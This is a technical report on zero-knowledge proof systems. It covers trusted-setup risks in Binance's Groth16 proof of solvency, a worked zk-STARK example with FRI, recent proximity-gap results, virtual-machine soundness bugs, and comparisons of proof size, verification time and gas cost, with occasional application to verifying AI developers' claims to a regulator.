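Binance has a motive to understate what it owes, and its own documents suggest that it also generated the keys. The instructions in its published code, *zkmerkle-proof-of-solvency* (2023), have the operator run a single "keygen" command to create the proving and verification keys. Version 1.0.2 adds that this takes about six hours on one machine. Neither version mentions outside contributors. In its launch announcement, Binance wrote that the system's security "relies heavily" on the setup of the two keys, and that it was still working on a decentralised setup. The documents don't establish whether Binance kept the secret used to generate the keys, and there is no evidence that it forged anything, but its customers had to trust that it had done neither.

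An exchange that knew the setup secret could publish an honest hash tree with false totals, then forge a proof that the balances added up to those totals. Every customer who looked for their own account would still find it, since that check uses only hashes.

An outside review of Binance's code found a different way to cheat, and none of its findings concerned who had run the setup (Ciattaglia, Barwikowski and colleagues, 2023, *Binance zk-SNARKs Proof of Solvency*). The circuit combined three numbers into one, as equity · 2<sup>128</sup> + debt · 2<sup>64</sup> + price, without limiting the size of the price. A debt of 2 with a price of 3 therefore gave the same result as a debt of 1 with a price of 2<sup>64</sup> + 3. An exchange could have used this to invent customers who owed it huge sums, reducing the reserves it appeared to need. Binance fixed the fault, but the reviewers warned that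 nobody could rely on proofs made before the fix.

*Proof of Reserves from Polynomial Commitment*, a later post on the BNB Chain forum, identifies Binance's system as Groth16 and calls a new trusted setup for it "challenging in practice". It announces a replacement that would use setups that other people have already run. The instructions in Binance's repository still contained the keygen command in March 2025. The Block's *Proof of Reserves* still describes Binance's system as based on zk-SNARKs, which would be true of either design.

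Other exchanges avoided the problem by choosing a different kind of proof. OKX (2023) announced a zk-STARK system for the same purpose in April 2023. *PoRv2* (Obici, 2025) describes a system that the security firm OtterSec built with the exchange Backpack, based on OKX's design. It has no setup secret, and its final proof is less than 500 KB. Somebody still has to confirm that the circuit is the right one. In the full check, the verifier's software rebuilds the circuit from public code, which can take several minutes. The quicker check that customers run on their own accounts skips this step and relies on the circuit data in the exchange's file.

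An AI developer that generated the keys for its own safety proofs would be in the same position as Binance, and common tools make this easy. The documentation for Sui, another blockchain, explains that each user can generate their own Groth16 parameters and warns about the randomly generated keys in its example. A regulator should therefore find out who made the verification key before considering any proof.

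### Is a setup harmless if only one party will check the proofs?

The case for letting a regulator run the setup alone rests on five premises:

1. Only someone who knows the setup secret can forge a proof.
2. The regulator ran the setup, so nobody else knows the secret.
3. The regulator has no reason to deceive itself.
4. Nobody else will rely on the proofs.
5. The developer checked the string, so the regulator can't use it to learn the weights.

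If all five hold, the setup can't harm anyone. *Spam Prevention Using zk-SNARKs for Anonymous Peer-to-Peer Content Sharing Systems* (Inselvini, 2019) makes a similar argument about an anonymous forum where a "rate-limiter" approves posts without seeing them, and users then prove to everyone else that they have an approval. If the rate-limiter ran the setup and kept the secret, it could forge only its own approvals, "which is obviously pointless" because it can already grant as many as it likes.

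Inselvini's argument holds without the fourth premise. Other users rely on the proofs, but they already depend on the rate-limiter's decisions, and a thief would gain no more from the setup secret than from the key that signs approvals. A regulator, by contrast, may have the power to approve a model but can't make a failing model pass the test. With the secret, the regulator could produce false evidence that the model had passed.

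The fourth premise is the least likely to last. Suppose someone harmed by the model sues the developer five years later, and the developer offers its proof as a defence. The court can't treat the proof as independent evidence, because the regulator could have made it itself. The court would have to rely on an official's testimony that the regulator received the proof from the developer and had deleted the secret. A foreign authority would have the same difficulty. If the developer still has the data, either could ask it to prove the claim again under a string to which that court or authority had contributed.

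Staff turnover undermines the third premise, which treats the regulator as one person. A few employees run the setup, and within ten years all of them may have left, some to work for the companies they used to regulate. Their successors can rely only on records that the setup secret was deleted, so they are trusting former colleagues, any of whom could have kept a copy and might now have a reason to use it.

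The second premise fails if someone steals the secret. When one organisation runs the whole setup, a thief has to break into only one site and may need only a few minutes of access while the secret is in a computer's memory. If the regulator, a university and a foreign authority each contribute from their own sites, the thief has to break into all three.

A regulator checking a claim once, only for its own purposes, can reasonably run the setup alone, as long as it deletes the secret straight away. If anyone else might need the proof, it should invite other participants. Extra contributions can't weaken the regulator's own assurance, and their main drawback is the time each contributor takes. The regulator should choose people whom a future court, successor or foreign authority is likely to trust, and must do so before the developer makes the proof.

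## How zk-STARKs avoid a trusted setup

A zk-STARK prover uses a hash function to commit to its polynomials before it learns the points at which they will be checked. Those points can therefore be public, and nobody has to generate a secret, whereas in Groth16 the point at which the polynomials are checked must stay secret.

Ben-Sasson, Bentov and colleagues (2018) built the first such system that could also verify general computations quickly, and described it in *Scalable, transparent, and post-quantum secure computational integrity*. STARK stands for "scalable transparent argument of knowledge". In their demonstration, the police prove to the public that a presidential candidate's DNA profile isn't in the forensic database, without revealing the profile or the database.

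### From a trace to polynomials

Suppose a prover claims to know a number that gives 16 after three squarings in the field with 17 elements. It starts with 3 and gets 9, then 13 (81 = 4 · 17 + 13), then 16 (169 = 9 · 17 + 16). The list 3, 9, 13, 16 is the execution trace, which records the state of the computation at every step. A real trace has a column for each register of the machine and often millions of rows.

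The trace is valid if each row is the square of the row before and the last row is 16. Because the same squaring constraint applies at every step, the verifier needs only a short description of the computation, however long it runs.

Now label the rows 1, 4, 16 and 13. These are the powers of 4 in this field, so multiplying a label by 4 gives the label of the next row. The polynomial through the four values is

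*P*(*X*) = 6 − 4*X* + 2*X*² − *X*³

The squaring constraint requires *P*(4*X*) − *P*(*X*)² to be zero at the first three labels, so (*X* − 1)(*X* − 4)(*X* − 16) must divide it. It does, with quotient *Q* = 1 + 4*X* − *X*³. The output constraint requires *P*(*X*) − 16 to be zero at the last label, so *X* − 13 must divide it, and the quotient is *B* = 6 + 6*X* − *X*². If the prover had written 15 in the last row and claimed 15 as the output, the squaring constraint would fail at the third row and the division would leave a remainder, as it did in Groth16.

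### Spreading an error over more points

A verifier that sampled a few rows of the trace would almost certainly miss one wrong row in a million. The prover therefore evaluates *P* at many more points than the trace has rows. In the example it uses eight:

| Point | 3 | 6 | 12 | 7 | 14 | 11 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of *P* | 2 | 8 | 14 | 5 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 16 |

A list of values of a polynomial of limited degree belongs to a Reed–Solomon code, a kind of error-correcting code. If the list is eight times as long as the trace, two polynomials that differ in a single row of the trace differ in more than seven-eighths of the list's entries, because different polynomials of low degree agree at few points. A few random samples will show the difference.

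The ratio of coefficients to points is the code's rate, which is 4/8 here and 1/8 in the longer list. At a lower rate, the prover does more work but the verifier needs fewer samples.

None of the eight points is a row label, because revealing *P* at any label would expose a row of the witness, and computing *Q* from the values of *P* at the labels of the first three rows would require dividing by zero.

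### Committing to the list

The prover commits to the list with a Merkle tree. It hashes each value, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. To reveal one value later, the prover sends it with the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, and the verifier uses these to recompute the root. For a list of 2<sup>23</sup> values (about eight million), the prover sends 23 neighbouring hashes. To change a value after publishing the root, the prover would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

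These hashes take up most of a proof. In *Scalable Zero Knowledge with no Trusted Setup*, Ben-Sasson, Bentov and colleagues reduce the number of hashes by using the same branch of the tree to store values that the verifier will need together, so one path covers them all.

### Mixing the polynomials

The verifier now picks random numbers, and the prover uses them to add the polynomials together. With 2 and 3, the mix is

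*F* = *P* + 2*Q* + 3*B* = 9 + 5*X* − *X*² − 3*X*³

If any of the three were not a polynomial of degree 3 or less, *F* would almost certainly not be one either, so the verifier needs to test only *F*. (The 2018 design runs two tests, one on a mix of the trace columns and one on the mixed constraints.)

The prover can't substitute an unrelated polynomial for *F*, because the verifier can compute *F* at any point on the list from the committed trace values. At the point 3, the verifier asks for *P*(3), which is 2, and the next-row value *P*(12), which is 14. In this field, *Q*(3) is then (14 − 2²) / ((3 − 1)(3 − 4)(3 − 16)) = 3, and *B*(3) is (2 − 16) / (3 − 13) = 15. So *F*(3) must be 2 + 2 · 3 + 3 · 15 = 53, which is 2 modulo 17.

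### Folding a polynomial with FRI

FRI (fast Reed–Solomon interactive oracle proof of proximity) tests whether a committed list comes from a low-degree polynomial, or nearly does. It repeatedly halves the degree until only a constant is left.

To fold *F*, separate its even and odd powers and write *Y* for *X*²:

*F* = (9 − *Y*) + *X*(5 − 3*Y*)

The verifier picks a random number, say 4, and the prover puts it in place of the *X* in front of the bracket:

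*F*<sub>1</sub>(*Y*) = (9 − *Y*) + 4(5 − 3*Y*) = 29 − 13*Y* = 12 + 4*Y*

The prover commits to the values of *F*<sub>1</sub> at the squares of the old points. There are only four squares because each point and its negative, such as 3 and 14 (which is −3), have the same square. If the verifier's next number is 2, *F*<sub>1</sub> folds to 12 + 2 · 4 = 20, which is 3.

| Polynomial | Points | Values |
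|---|---|---|
| *F* = 9 + 5*X* − *X*² − 3*X*³ | 3, 6, 12, 7, 14, 11, 5, 10 | 2, 1, 11, 3, 15, 13, 8, 2 |
| *F*<sub>1</sub> = 12 + 4*Y* | 9, 2, 8, 15 | 14, 3, 10, 4 |
| *F*<sub>2</sub> = 3 | 13, 4 | 3, 3 |

The verifier then checks the folding at random points. If it picks 3, it asks for *F*(3) and *F*(14), which are 2 and 15. Half their sum is the even part, 17/2 = 0. Their difference divided by 2 · 3 is the odd part, 12. The folded value should therefore be 0 + 4 · 12 = 48, or 14, which matches *F*<sub>1</sub>(9) in the table. The same calculation on *F*<sub>1</sub>(9) = 14 and *F*<sub>1</sub>(8) = 10 gives 3, which matches the final constant.

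A prover whose list doesn't come from a low-degree polynomial can reach a constant only by folding incorrectly at many points, and every query has a good chance of hitting one of them. A polynomial with a million coefficients takes only 20 foldings, so the verifier's work grows very slowly with the size of the computation. (The 2018 software used a field with 2<sup>64</sup> elements in which points pair up differently, but the principle is the same.)

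### Replacing the verifier's choices with a hash

So far, the verifier has sent random numbers during the proof. The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces these numbers with hash outputs, so the proof becomes a single message. The prover hashes the statement and the root of the trace to get the mixing numbers, adds each new root to the hash input to get the next folding number, and then hashes everything to get the query points. The verifier recomputes these hashes from the proof.

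The prover must commit to *F* before learning the folding number. If it knew in advance that the number would be 4, it could add 4*X*⁴ − *X*⁵ to *F*, which would raise the degree from 3 to 5. The even part of this addition is 4*Y*² and the odd part is −*Y*², so folding with 4 gives 4*Y*² − 4*Y*² = 0. The forbidden terms would vanish, and every later check would pass. If the folding number were 5 instead, −*Y*² would remain.

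If a program leaves a value out of the hash, the prover can choose that value after seeing the challenge, which is the same kind of opportunity.

Without a live verifier, the prover can also make as many attempts as it likes in private, changing some detail each time to get new challenges. A regulator asking the questions itself might accept a one-in-a-billion chance of being fooled, since it would notice the failed attempts, but a non-interactive proof needs a far smaller chance. Designers make each attempt take more computation through "grinding". Before learning the query points, the prover has to find a number that makes a hash start with, say, 20 zero bits. This takes about a million tries, which an honest prover does once and a cheating prover has to repeat for every attempt.

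The interactive version needs only a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. The single-message version relies on a stronger assumption, the random oracle model, which treats the hash as a public random function. Starknet's *Explore the Full Security Analysis of STARK* introduces a detailed analysis of one STARK system in this model, and the engineering company Nethermind independently showed that FRI stays secure under Fiat–Shamir.

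### Hiding the witness

The toy proof above isn't zero-knowledge. Each value of *P* that the prover reveals leaks some information about the trace, and anyone with four of them could reconstruct *P* and recover the secret 3.

The prover fixes this by adding a random multiple of *X*⁴ − 1, which is zero at all four row labels and so leaves the trace unchanged. At the point 3, *X*⁴ − 1 is 12. If the random number is 5, the revealed value becomes 2 + 5 · 12 = 62, which is 11 modulo 17. Every value from 0 to 16 was equally likely, so the verifier learns nothing about the trace from the 11 alone. A prover that reveals more values needs more random coefficients, and it must also disguise the values from the folding steps.

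A STARK doesn't have to hide the witness. Hiding it takes extra computation, and a blockchain that only needs a short proof about public transactions has nothing to hide. SCI, the predecessor of the 2018 system, didn't include this feature. A developer with secret weights therefore has to check whether its software masks the witness, whatever the product is called, because a leak from a published proof can't be undone.

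### What "transparent" removes

Ben-Sasson and colleagues call a system transparent if the verifier sends only "public random coins". No ceremony is needed, even for a new grading program, so there is no setup secret to steal and there are no participants who might conspire. The three rival states could all use the same parameters without contributing anything, and a court examining the proof ten years later is in as good a position to check it as the regulator was.

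The verifier still relies on several things:

- **The hash function.** Someone who can find collisions can change committed values. The length of the hash matters too. An audit by zkSecurity of Integrity, a STARK verifier for the Starknet blockchain, notes that version 5 of the protocol allowed only 160-bit commitment hashes, while version 6 also allows 248 bits. Finding a collision in a 160-bit hash takes about 2<sup>80</sup> steps, so no number of queries can raise such a system above 80 bits.
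- **The parameters.** LambdaClass' *STARKs protocol* lists the rate, the amount of grinding, the number of queries and the hash function among the values that both sides must know in advance. A verifier that let the prover choose them would accept a proof with one query.
- **The verifier program.** It has to contain the right circuit, perform every check and include every value in the Fiat–Shamir hash.

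Hash functions that need few equations inside a circuit are newer, and cryptographers have spent less time attacking them. Danga (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* that in November 2026 researchers at the Ethereum Foundation chose one that builds on a hash Ethereum already uses.

Anyone can inspect all of this, unlike the deletion of a setup secret. But a mistake in any part can let whoever finds it forge proofs, as the mistake in FOOM Cash's key did.

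### How many queries a proof needs

Mixing and folding are safe only if they don't hide errors, a property cryptographers describe with proximity gaps. A mix adds a random multiple of one list of values to another. A code has a proximity gap up to a distance δ if, whenever many mixes of two lists differ from low-degree polynomials at no more than a fraction δ of the points, both lists do too, and at the same points. The larger the δ for which this holds, the more likely each query is to catch a cheating prover, because the verifier can assume that the prover's list is wrong at nearly that fraction of points.

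The proven limit of the gap was 1 minus the square root of the rate, known as the Johnson bound (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025, *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes*). At a rate of 1/8, a query then misses a cheat with a probability of up to √(1/8), or about 0.354, and is worth 1.5 bits. For years, designers assumed that the gap extended almost to 1 minus the rate, which would lower the probability of a miss to 1/8 and make each query worth 3 bits.

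Suppose the target is 128 bits and grinding supplies 20 of them. The queries have to supply the other 108.

| Basis at a rate of 1/8 | Chance that a query misses | Bits per query | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older conjecture | 0.125 | 3 | 36 |
| Johnson bound | 0.354 | 1.5 | 72 |
| Bound proven by 2018 | 0.5 | 1 | 108 |

The part of the proof that answers queries therefore doubles if the designer relies on the Johnson bound instead of the older conjecture. Ben-Sasson and colleagues used conjectures for their measurements, and said that doing without them could triple the number of queries and would increase the prover's time by less than 1%.

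Real systems have also often relied on conjectures. Comments in RISC Zero's code from around 2024 list a target of 100 bits of "conjectured soundness". If queries alone supply 100 bits under the older conjecture, the Johnson bound guarantees only about 50 bits from the same queries.

The 72 queries are also slightly too few, because the security proofs require a margin below the Johnson bound. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) gives an explicit formula. At a rate of 1/8 and a margin of about 0.06, each query contributes 1.28 bits of security, so the verifier needs 85. The random mix can also hide an error, and more queries don't reduce that chance. For a list of 2<sup>20</sup> points and a field with 2<sup>120</sup> elements, the formula limits the chance to about one in 2<sup>87</sup>. To reach 128 bits at that step, the designer would need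 a field with about 2<sup>161</sup> elements, or extra grinding.

### The conjecture falls, and partly returns

In early November 2025, six papers on these questions appeared within a week, and three of them disproved forms of the conjecture. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved versions that designers had used for FRI and three newer tests. Benjamin Diamond and Angus Gruen disproved another strong version.

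Ben-Sasson and colleagues found codes for which the number of bad mixes grows faster than any fixed power of the list's length. Their strongest examples use fields where 1 + 1 = 0. Most recent systems use fields built from large primes, for which the researchers could show only a small drop in the error rate after mixing. In one example, with a field of about 2<sup>124</sup> elements, the original lists were wrong at 50.4% of the points, while every mix was wrong at no more than 50%.

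They also attacked part of a STARK directly, using the false statement that each number in a circle is one more than the number before it. This is impossible because going all the way round would make a number larger than itself. A cheating prover could still get through the mixing stage with lists much closer to low-degree polynomials than they should have been. Its probability of success was roughly one over the length of the list, however large the field. But the attack threatens only codes in which a single list lies close to a huge number of polynomials, and this can't happen within the Johnson bound.

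None of this broke any deployed system that had calculated its bits of security from the Johnson bound. For other systems, zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* estimates that moving to fully proven parameters would roughly double proof sizes and verification times, while moving only to the nearest unrefuted parameters would increase them by at most 2% or 3%. The prover's time hardly changes in either case. The documentation of Plonky3, a toolkit for building such systems, now warns against calculating security by multiplying the number of queries by the bits of security each was supposed to add.

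The Ethereum Foundation had announced a million-dollar Proximity Prize for settling the remaining questions. Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi's *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (2026) surveyed these questions in April. In August, the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) invited people to use their own AI agents to work on a related problem. Lean verifies each result, and a public leaderboard ranks the results by the security they prove.

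By October, mathematicians had proved a weaker form of the conjecture with the help of AI. Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi (2026) explain the proofs in *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity*. Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues showed that only a limited number of low-degree polynomials can lie close to any one list, even at distances almost as large as the one in the old conjecture. Jeronimo then extended their method to proximity gaps. The theorem covers sufficiently long lists over fields built from a prime larger than the number of coefficients. The field with about 2<sup>124</sup> elements is built from the prime 2<sup>31</sup> − 1, so it qualifies for any polynomial with fewer than about two billion coefficients, but the field in the 2018 software is built from the prime 2 and doesn't qualify.

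This result doesn't contradict the refutations, because it allows more bad mixes. For a list of length *n*, there can be as many as *n<sup>C</sup>* bad mixes, where *C* depends on the rate and on how close the designer goes to the limit. If *n* is 2<sup>20</sup> and the field has 2<sup>124</sup> elements, the chance of a bad mix is at most one in 2<sup>104</sup> when *C* is 1 and at most one in 2<sup>24</sup> when *C* is 5. When *C* is 7, the theorem guarantees nothing. Designers can't use this theorem to justify going back to 36 queries until somebody proves that *C* is small for the parameters they use.

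### The Ethereum Foundation's targets

Ethereum wants its validators to be able to check a proof of each block instead of repeating all the transactions, a plan that Ethereum Foundation's *L1-zkEVM Roadmap 2026* sets out. A forged proof could create money from nothing. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, wrote that with conjectures falling, a system advertised at 100 bits might really offer 80. He announced three deadlines for the teams building these provers:

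| Deadline | Provable security | Largest final proof | Also required |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of February 2026 | – | – | Integration with soundcalc, a public tool that estimates security from the latest results |
| End of May 2026 | 100 bits | 600 KiB | A sketch of why the combination of several proofs is sound |
| End of 2026 | 128 bits | 300 KiB | A formal argument for the same |

(A KiB is 1,024 bytes.) The last target is demanding because it requires 28 more bits of security in a proof half the size. When the foundation announced the targets, CryptoSlate doubted in *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* that all the major teams would meet them. As of early December 2026, it is unclear which teams, if any, have met the May target or will meet the December one.

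The requirement about combining proofs matters because these systems split a long computation into pieces, prove each piece, and then prove that they checked those proofs. Every team does this differently, and an error in combining the proofs can make the final proof unsound even if each individual proof is sound.

Tests newer than FRI can make proofs smaller. Gal Arnon, Alessandro Chiesa, Giacomo Fenzi and Eylon Yogev introduced STIR in 2024 and its successor WHIR soon afterwards. FRI shortens the list as fast as it lowers the degree, so the rate stays at 1/8. STIR shortens the list more slowly, which lowers the rate in every round and makes each later query more likely to catch a false proof.

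For example, suppose both tests cut the degree to a quarter in each of five rounds. Under the Johnson bound, each of FRI's 72 queries needs an answer in every round, or 360 answers in all. If STIR halves the list each time, the rate falls from 1/8 to 1/16, 1/32 and so on, and the rounds need about 72, 54, 44, 36 and 31 queries, or 237 in all. WHIR works similarly but is faster to verify, and it can also check a condition on the polynomial, such as its value at a given point. Kadianakis names it as one way to meet the targets. But it doesn't avoid the mathematical question, since one of the conjectures that Crites and Stewart refuted was WHIR's own.

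### Bugs in STARK-based virtual machines

Many STARK systems are virtual machines, in which one fixed circuit imitates a processor and the prover can run any program on it. A regulator could change its grading program without needing a new circuit. But the circuit must describe every instruction correctly, and a single missing equation can let a prover insert a false result.

RISC Zero disclosed such a gap in version 2.0 of its machine in June 2025. When an instruction read two registers, a dishonest prover could make the machine use the second register's value for both. Suppose a program compares the limit of 100 with a count of 900 harmful answers. The prover could make it compare 900 with 900 instead, so the program would conclude that the count didn't exceed the limit. The proof system itself would work correctly, and the regulator would accept the proof. RISC Zero closed the gap in version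 2.1.

Succinct, which develops a rival machine, SP1, disclosed problems in SP1 version 3 in January 2025. The verifier had omitted some checks, and the software had left some values out of the Fiat–Shamir hash. Adding queries would not have protected either company's users, since queries only test whether the prover followed the rules that the program enforces.

Developers have begun to look for such errors with formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. According to 品傳媒's *以太坊leanVM完成形式化驗證 後量子轉型目標提前至2028年底* (2026), the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake announced on 3 November 2026 that leanVM, a very small virtual machine for combining digital signatures, had been formally verified from end to end. The Ethereum Foundation is also running a three-year, $20 million programme to verify the larger virtual machines that process Ethereum's blocks.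 A verified program can still be wrong if its specification is wrong, so somebody has to check that the specification describes the rules the regulator intended.

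## Proof size, verification cost and hybrid proofs

An ordinary computer can check a Groth16 proof or a STARK in well under a second. The two differ far more in size. A Groth16 proof can be as short as 128 bytes, while a STARK is usually 50 to 300 kilobytes. This difference matters little for proofs stored on a disk, but blockchains charge for every byte, so many blockchain projects convert a STARK into a small pairing-based proof before publishing it.

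### A Groth16 proof in bytes

A Groth16 proof has two points from the first elliptic-curve group (*A* and *C*) and one from the second (*B*). A program can send each point as its *x* coordinate and one extra bit, because the curve's equation gives *y*² from *x* and the bit picks the right square root. A first-group coordinate takes 32 bytes on BN254 and 48 on BLS12-381, a newer curve that Zcash's Sapling uses. Second-group coordinates are pairs of such numbers, so *B* is twice as long as *A* or *C*.

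| Curve | *A* | *B* | *C* | Compressed proof | Uncompressed proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN254 | 32 | 64 | 32 | 128 bytes | 256 bytes |
| BLS12-381 | 48 | 96 | 48 | 192 bytes | 384 bytes |

Končius, Košubienė and colleagues give different proof sizes, 192 and 288 bytes, in *Comparative Analysis and Implementation of Zero-Knowledge Proof Libraries for Digital Identity* because they count all three points as equally long. The snarkjs toolkit produces proofs of about 800 bytes because it writes the eight numbers in decimal, with up to 77 digits each.

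To check a proof, the verifier first confirms that the three points lie on the curve and belong to the right groups. It then combines the public values into one point and computes three pairings, using a precomputed value for the constant *e*(α, β).

### How a STARK grows

A STARK proof grows slowly with the length of the computation. Suppose a trace has 2<sup>20</sup> rows (about a million), with the 72 queries and the rate of 1/8 from the earlier example. The first list has 2<sup>23</sup> values, so each query needs 23 hashes for that list. The next list is half as long and needs 22 hashes, and so on down to 4, for a total of 270 hashes per query. At 32 bytes per hash, the 72 queries take up about 620 KB.

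Doubling the trace adds one more list at the start, which takes 24 hashes per query, so the proof grows by 9%. A trace of 2<sup>30</sup> rows, about a thousand times longer than the first trace, takes 555 hashes per query and gives a proof roughly twice the size. The proof size therefore grows with the square of the logarithm of the computation's length.

Real proofs are shorter than this calculation suggests. Designers fold by a factor of 8 or 16 instead of 2, which leaves fewer lists to open, and they send any hash shared by several queries only once. Ethereum IPTF gives 50 to 200 KB as typical for privacy applications.

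The verifier's work grows at about the same rate as the proof size. In the example, the verifier recomputes about 19,000 hashes, which takes a modern processor a few milliseconds. Končius and colleagues cite measurements from the 2018 STARK paper in which verification took less than a tenth of a second for computations of up to 34 billion gates.

### Two published comparisons

Two recent papers measured a pairing-based system and a STARK side by side, and in both of them the STARK was faster to verify.

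*A Comparative Analysis of zk-SNARKs and zk-STARKs* (Nainwal, Kamble and Awathare, 2025) tests two open-source programs on an Apple laptop and three other machines. *zk-DEAP* (Ramanan, Haldeman and Apthorpe, 2026) presents a protocol for adding up private numbers, such as votes, and tests it with different proof systems on a laptop processor.

| | Pairing-based: prove | Pairing-based: verify | Pairing-based: size | STARK: prove | STARK: verify | STARK: size |
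|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nainwal and colleagues (Apple laptop) | 55 ms | 1,807 ms | 384 bytes | 3,809 ms | 472 ms | 68,564 bytes |
| Ramanan and colleagues | 79.73 ms | 9.70 ms | 1,981 bytes | 72.86 ms | 1.14 ms | 18,803 bytes |

The programs that Nainwal and colleagues compared prove different claims. One proves knowledge of a solution to *x*³ + *x* + 5 = 35, which takes a handful of equations. The other proves about a thousand steps of a sequence in which each number is the sum of the squares of the previous two. Both are teaching code. The first has its setup secret written into the source, and the second evaluates polynomials without the fast Fourier transform that practical STARK provers rely on. The timings of 55 ms and 3,809 ms are therefore little evidence of which system proves a given claim faster.

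The first program may not be Groth16. The paper's proof has eight points, and the verifier's five checks contain twelve pairings. Those figures match the older design that Groth improved on; Groth16 has three points and three pairings. The 384 bytes probably cover only three of the eight points, written with a redundant third coordinate. All eight would take 576 bytes, which matches the 0.6 KB in the paper's introduction.

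Twelve pairings don't explain a verification time of 1,807 ms either. In tests by Končius and colleagues, the gnark library, written in the same programming language, verified a Groth16 proof in 1.0 ms. The other machines also gave odd results. A Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, verified both kinds of proof about twice as fast as the Apple laptop, while a PC running Ubuntu took 42 seconds to verify the pairing-based proof.

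The STARK program is also far too insecure for real use. It draws its random challenges from a field with about 3.2 billion elements, so a cheating prover who needs one particular challenge could expect to get it within a few billion attempts. This limits the program to about 32 bits of security. Nainwal and colleagues warn that their simplified constraints affect both soundness and timings.

The comparison by Ramanan and colleagues is much better matched. Each participant encrypts a 0 or a 1 and proves that the encrypted number is one of the two. Both versions of the proof contain the same parts: 63 rounds of a hash function designed for proof systems, an equation that ties the proof to the encrypted number, and two checks that a value is 0 or 1.

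However, the pairing-based system here is Halo2, a relative of PLONK, and its verifier does more work than Groth16's. Verifying a Groth16 proof usually takes 1 to 2 ms with fast software, which would put it roughly level with the STARK. The sizes in the table also include the encrypted number, a signature and other data. Without these, the Halo2 proof is 1,472 bytes and the STARK is 18,342 bytes, about 12 times as long. The STARK would be about 143 times as long as a 128-byte Groth16 proof.

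The claim was tiny, with a trace of only 64 rows. A STARK about a neural network would be longer and slower to check, while the Halo2 proof's size and verification time would stay about the same. The STARK also had roughly 100 bits of conjectured security, and Ramanan and colleagues estimate that reaching 128 bits would make the proof about 50% longer. The proving times are too close to rank, given the STARK's standard deviation of 89 ms. The experiment still shows that a STARK can be faster to verify than a pairing-based proof when the claim is small.

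### Benchmarks on equal statements

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Frameworks* (Sheybani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares 18 systems more fairly, using each to prove the same two statements on one desktop computer and averaging ten runs. One statement is that the prover knows a 512-bit message with a given SHA-256 hash, which takes 59,281 equations to express.

| System | Prove | Verify | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
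| Groth16 (Arkworks library) | 567 ms | 1.3 ms | 128 bytes |
| Groth16 (gnark) | 149 ms | 1.4 ms | 164 bytes |
| Groth16 (snarkjs) | 1,919 ms | 637 ms | 805 bytes |
| STARK (Miden) | 514 ms | 11 ms | 71 KB |
| STARK (RISC Zero) | 4,197 ms | 45 ms | 215 KB |

With fast software, Groth16 proofs are 8 to 35 times quicker to verify than the two STARKs. But the choice of library affects verification time more than the choice of proof system, since snarkjs takes over 400 times as long as gnark to check the same kind of proof. Končius and colleagues found an even wider spread when they used five Groth16 libraries to prove that someone was over 18. Verification took from 1.0 ms with gnark to 682 ms with snarkjs.

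In the other test, the prover shows that two secret 32 × 32 matrices multiply to a public one. Matrix multiplication takes up most of a neural network's computing time. Arkworks needed 46 ms to prove the result and RISC Zero 57 seconds, while Miden ran out of memory. RISC Zero and Miden are virtual machines that have to prove every step of an imitated processor, so the thousandfold gap doesn't measure how much slower STARK provers are in general. Arkworks took 2.6 ms to verify the result, twice as long as for the hash, probably because the public matrix has 1,024 entries and the verifier has to multiply a point by each one. A regulator can avoid this by making only a hash of a long list public.

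The STARK systems' proofs have since become faster to verify. *Benchmarks Report*, which covers the first quarter of 2026, measured 15 systems on one Apple M1 computer. RISC Zero's proofs were still 218 KB long but took only 12.5 ms to verify. Miden's proof of a SHA-256 hash was 130 KB long and took 1.5 ms to verify.

Seven of those 15 systems don't hide the witness, and six provide only 96 to 100 bits of security. Just two, ProveKit and Ligetron, combine zero knowledge, 128-bit security and resistance to quantum computers. ProveKit's proofs are 388 to 614 KB, and Ligetron's are 3 to 12 MB. A developer with secret weights needs at least zero knowledge and 128-bit security, so may be unable to use the shortest STARKs in a benchmark.

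In *A Unified Framework for Contract-Validated Benchmarking of Zero-Knowledge Proving Systems*, Hulek, Peresini and Homoliak (2026) used a program to check that every system was proving the same public claim. Groth16 proofs stayed under a kilobyte, and Winterfell, the STARK library that Ramanan and colleagues used, had the lowest verification time. Winterfell and Plonky3, both hash-based, also needed the least proving time and memory on eight processor cores. Cao, Cosby and colleagues (2026) ran the same small neural networks through Groth16, Winterfell and four other systems, but compared proving time and memory, not proof size.

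### What a blockchain contract pays

Anyone who sends a transaction to Ethereum pays for it in gas, a unit that covers both computation and data. Since an upgrade in 2019, the network has charged 45,000 gas for a pairing check plus 34,000 for each pairing in it. The built-in operation can only report whether a product of pairings equals 1, so a contract can't use the stored constant *e*(α, β) and has to compute a fourth pairing. It also takes uncompressed points, so the proof is 256 bytes long. With the regulator's three public values, a Groth16 check costs:

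| Item | Gas |
|---|---|
| Sending any transaction | 21,000 |
| 356 bytes of data, at up to 16 gas each | 5,696 |
| Three public values, at 6,150 each | 18,450 |
| Four pairings | 181,000 |
| Total | 226,146 |

The contract's own bookkeeping adds a little to the cost. Since May 2025, Ethereum has also supported BLS12-381, where the same check costs only about 4% more than on BN254. Developers who worry about BN254's strength therefore have little financial reason to stay with it.

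A 300 KB STARK proof needs no pairings, but its data alone makes it far more expensive than a Groth16 proof. The minimum charge for transactions that carry a lot of data is 40 gas per non-zero byte. Nearly all the bytes of a proof are non-zero, so the STARK costs 12 million gas, or 53 times as much as the Groth16 check. This charge also covers the verification itself if that uses less than about 7 million gas.

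Reactive Network's *Glamsterdam Gives Ethereum a Second Gas Meter* put the block limit at roughly 60 million gas in August 2026, so five such proofs would fill a block. The sender would also have to split each proof across at least three transactions, because Ethereum's software doesn't relay transactions with more than 128 KB of data.

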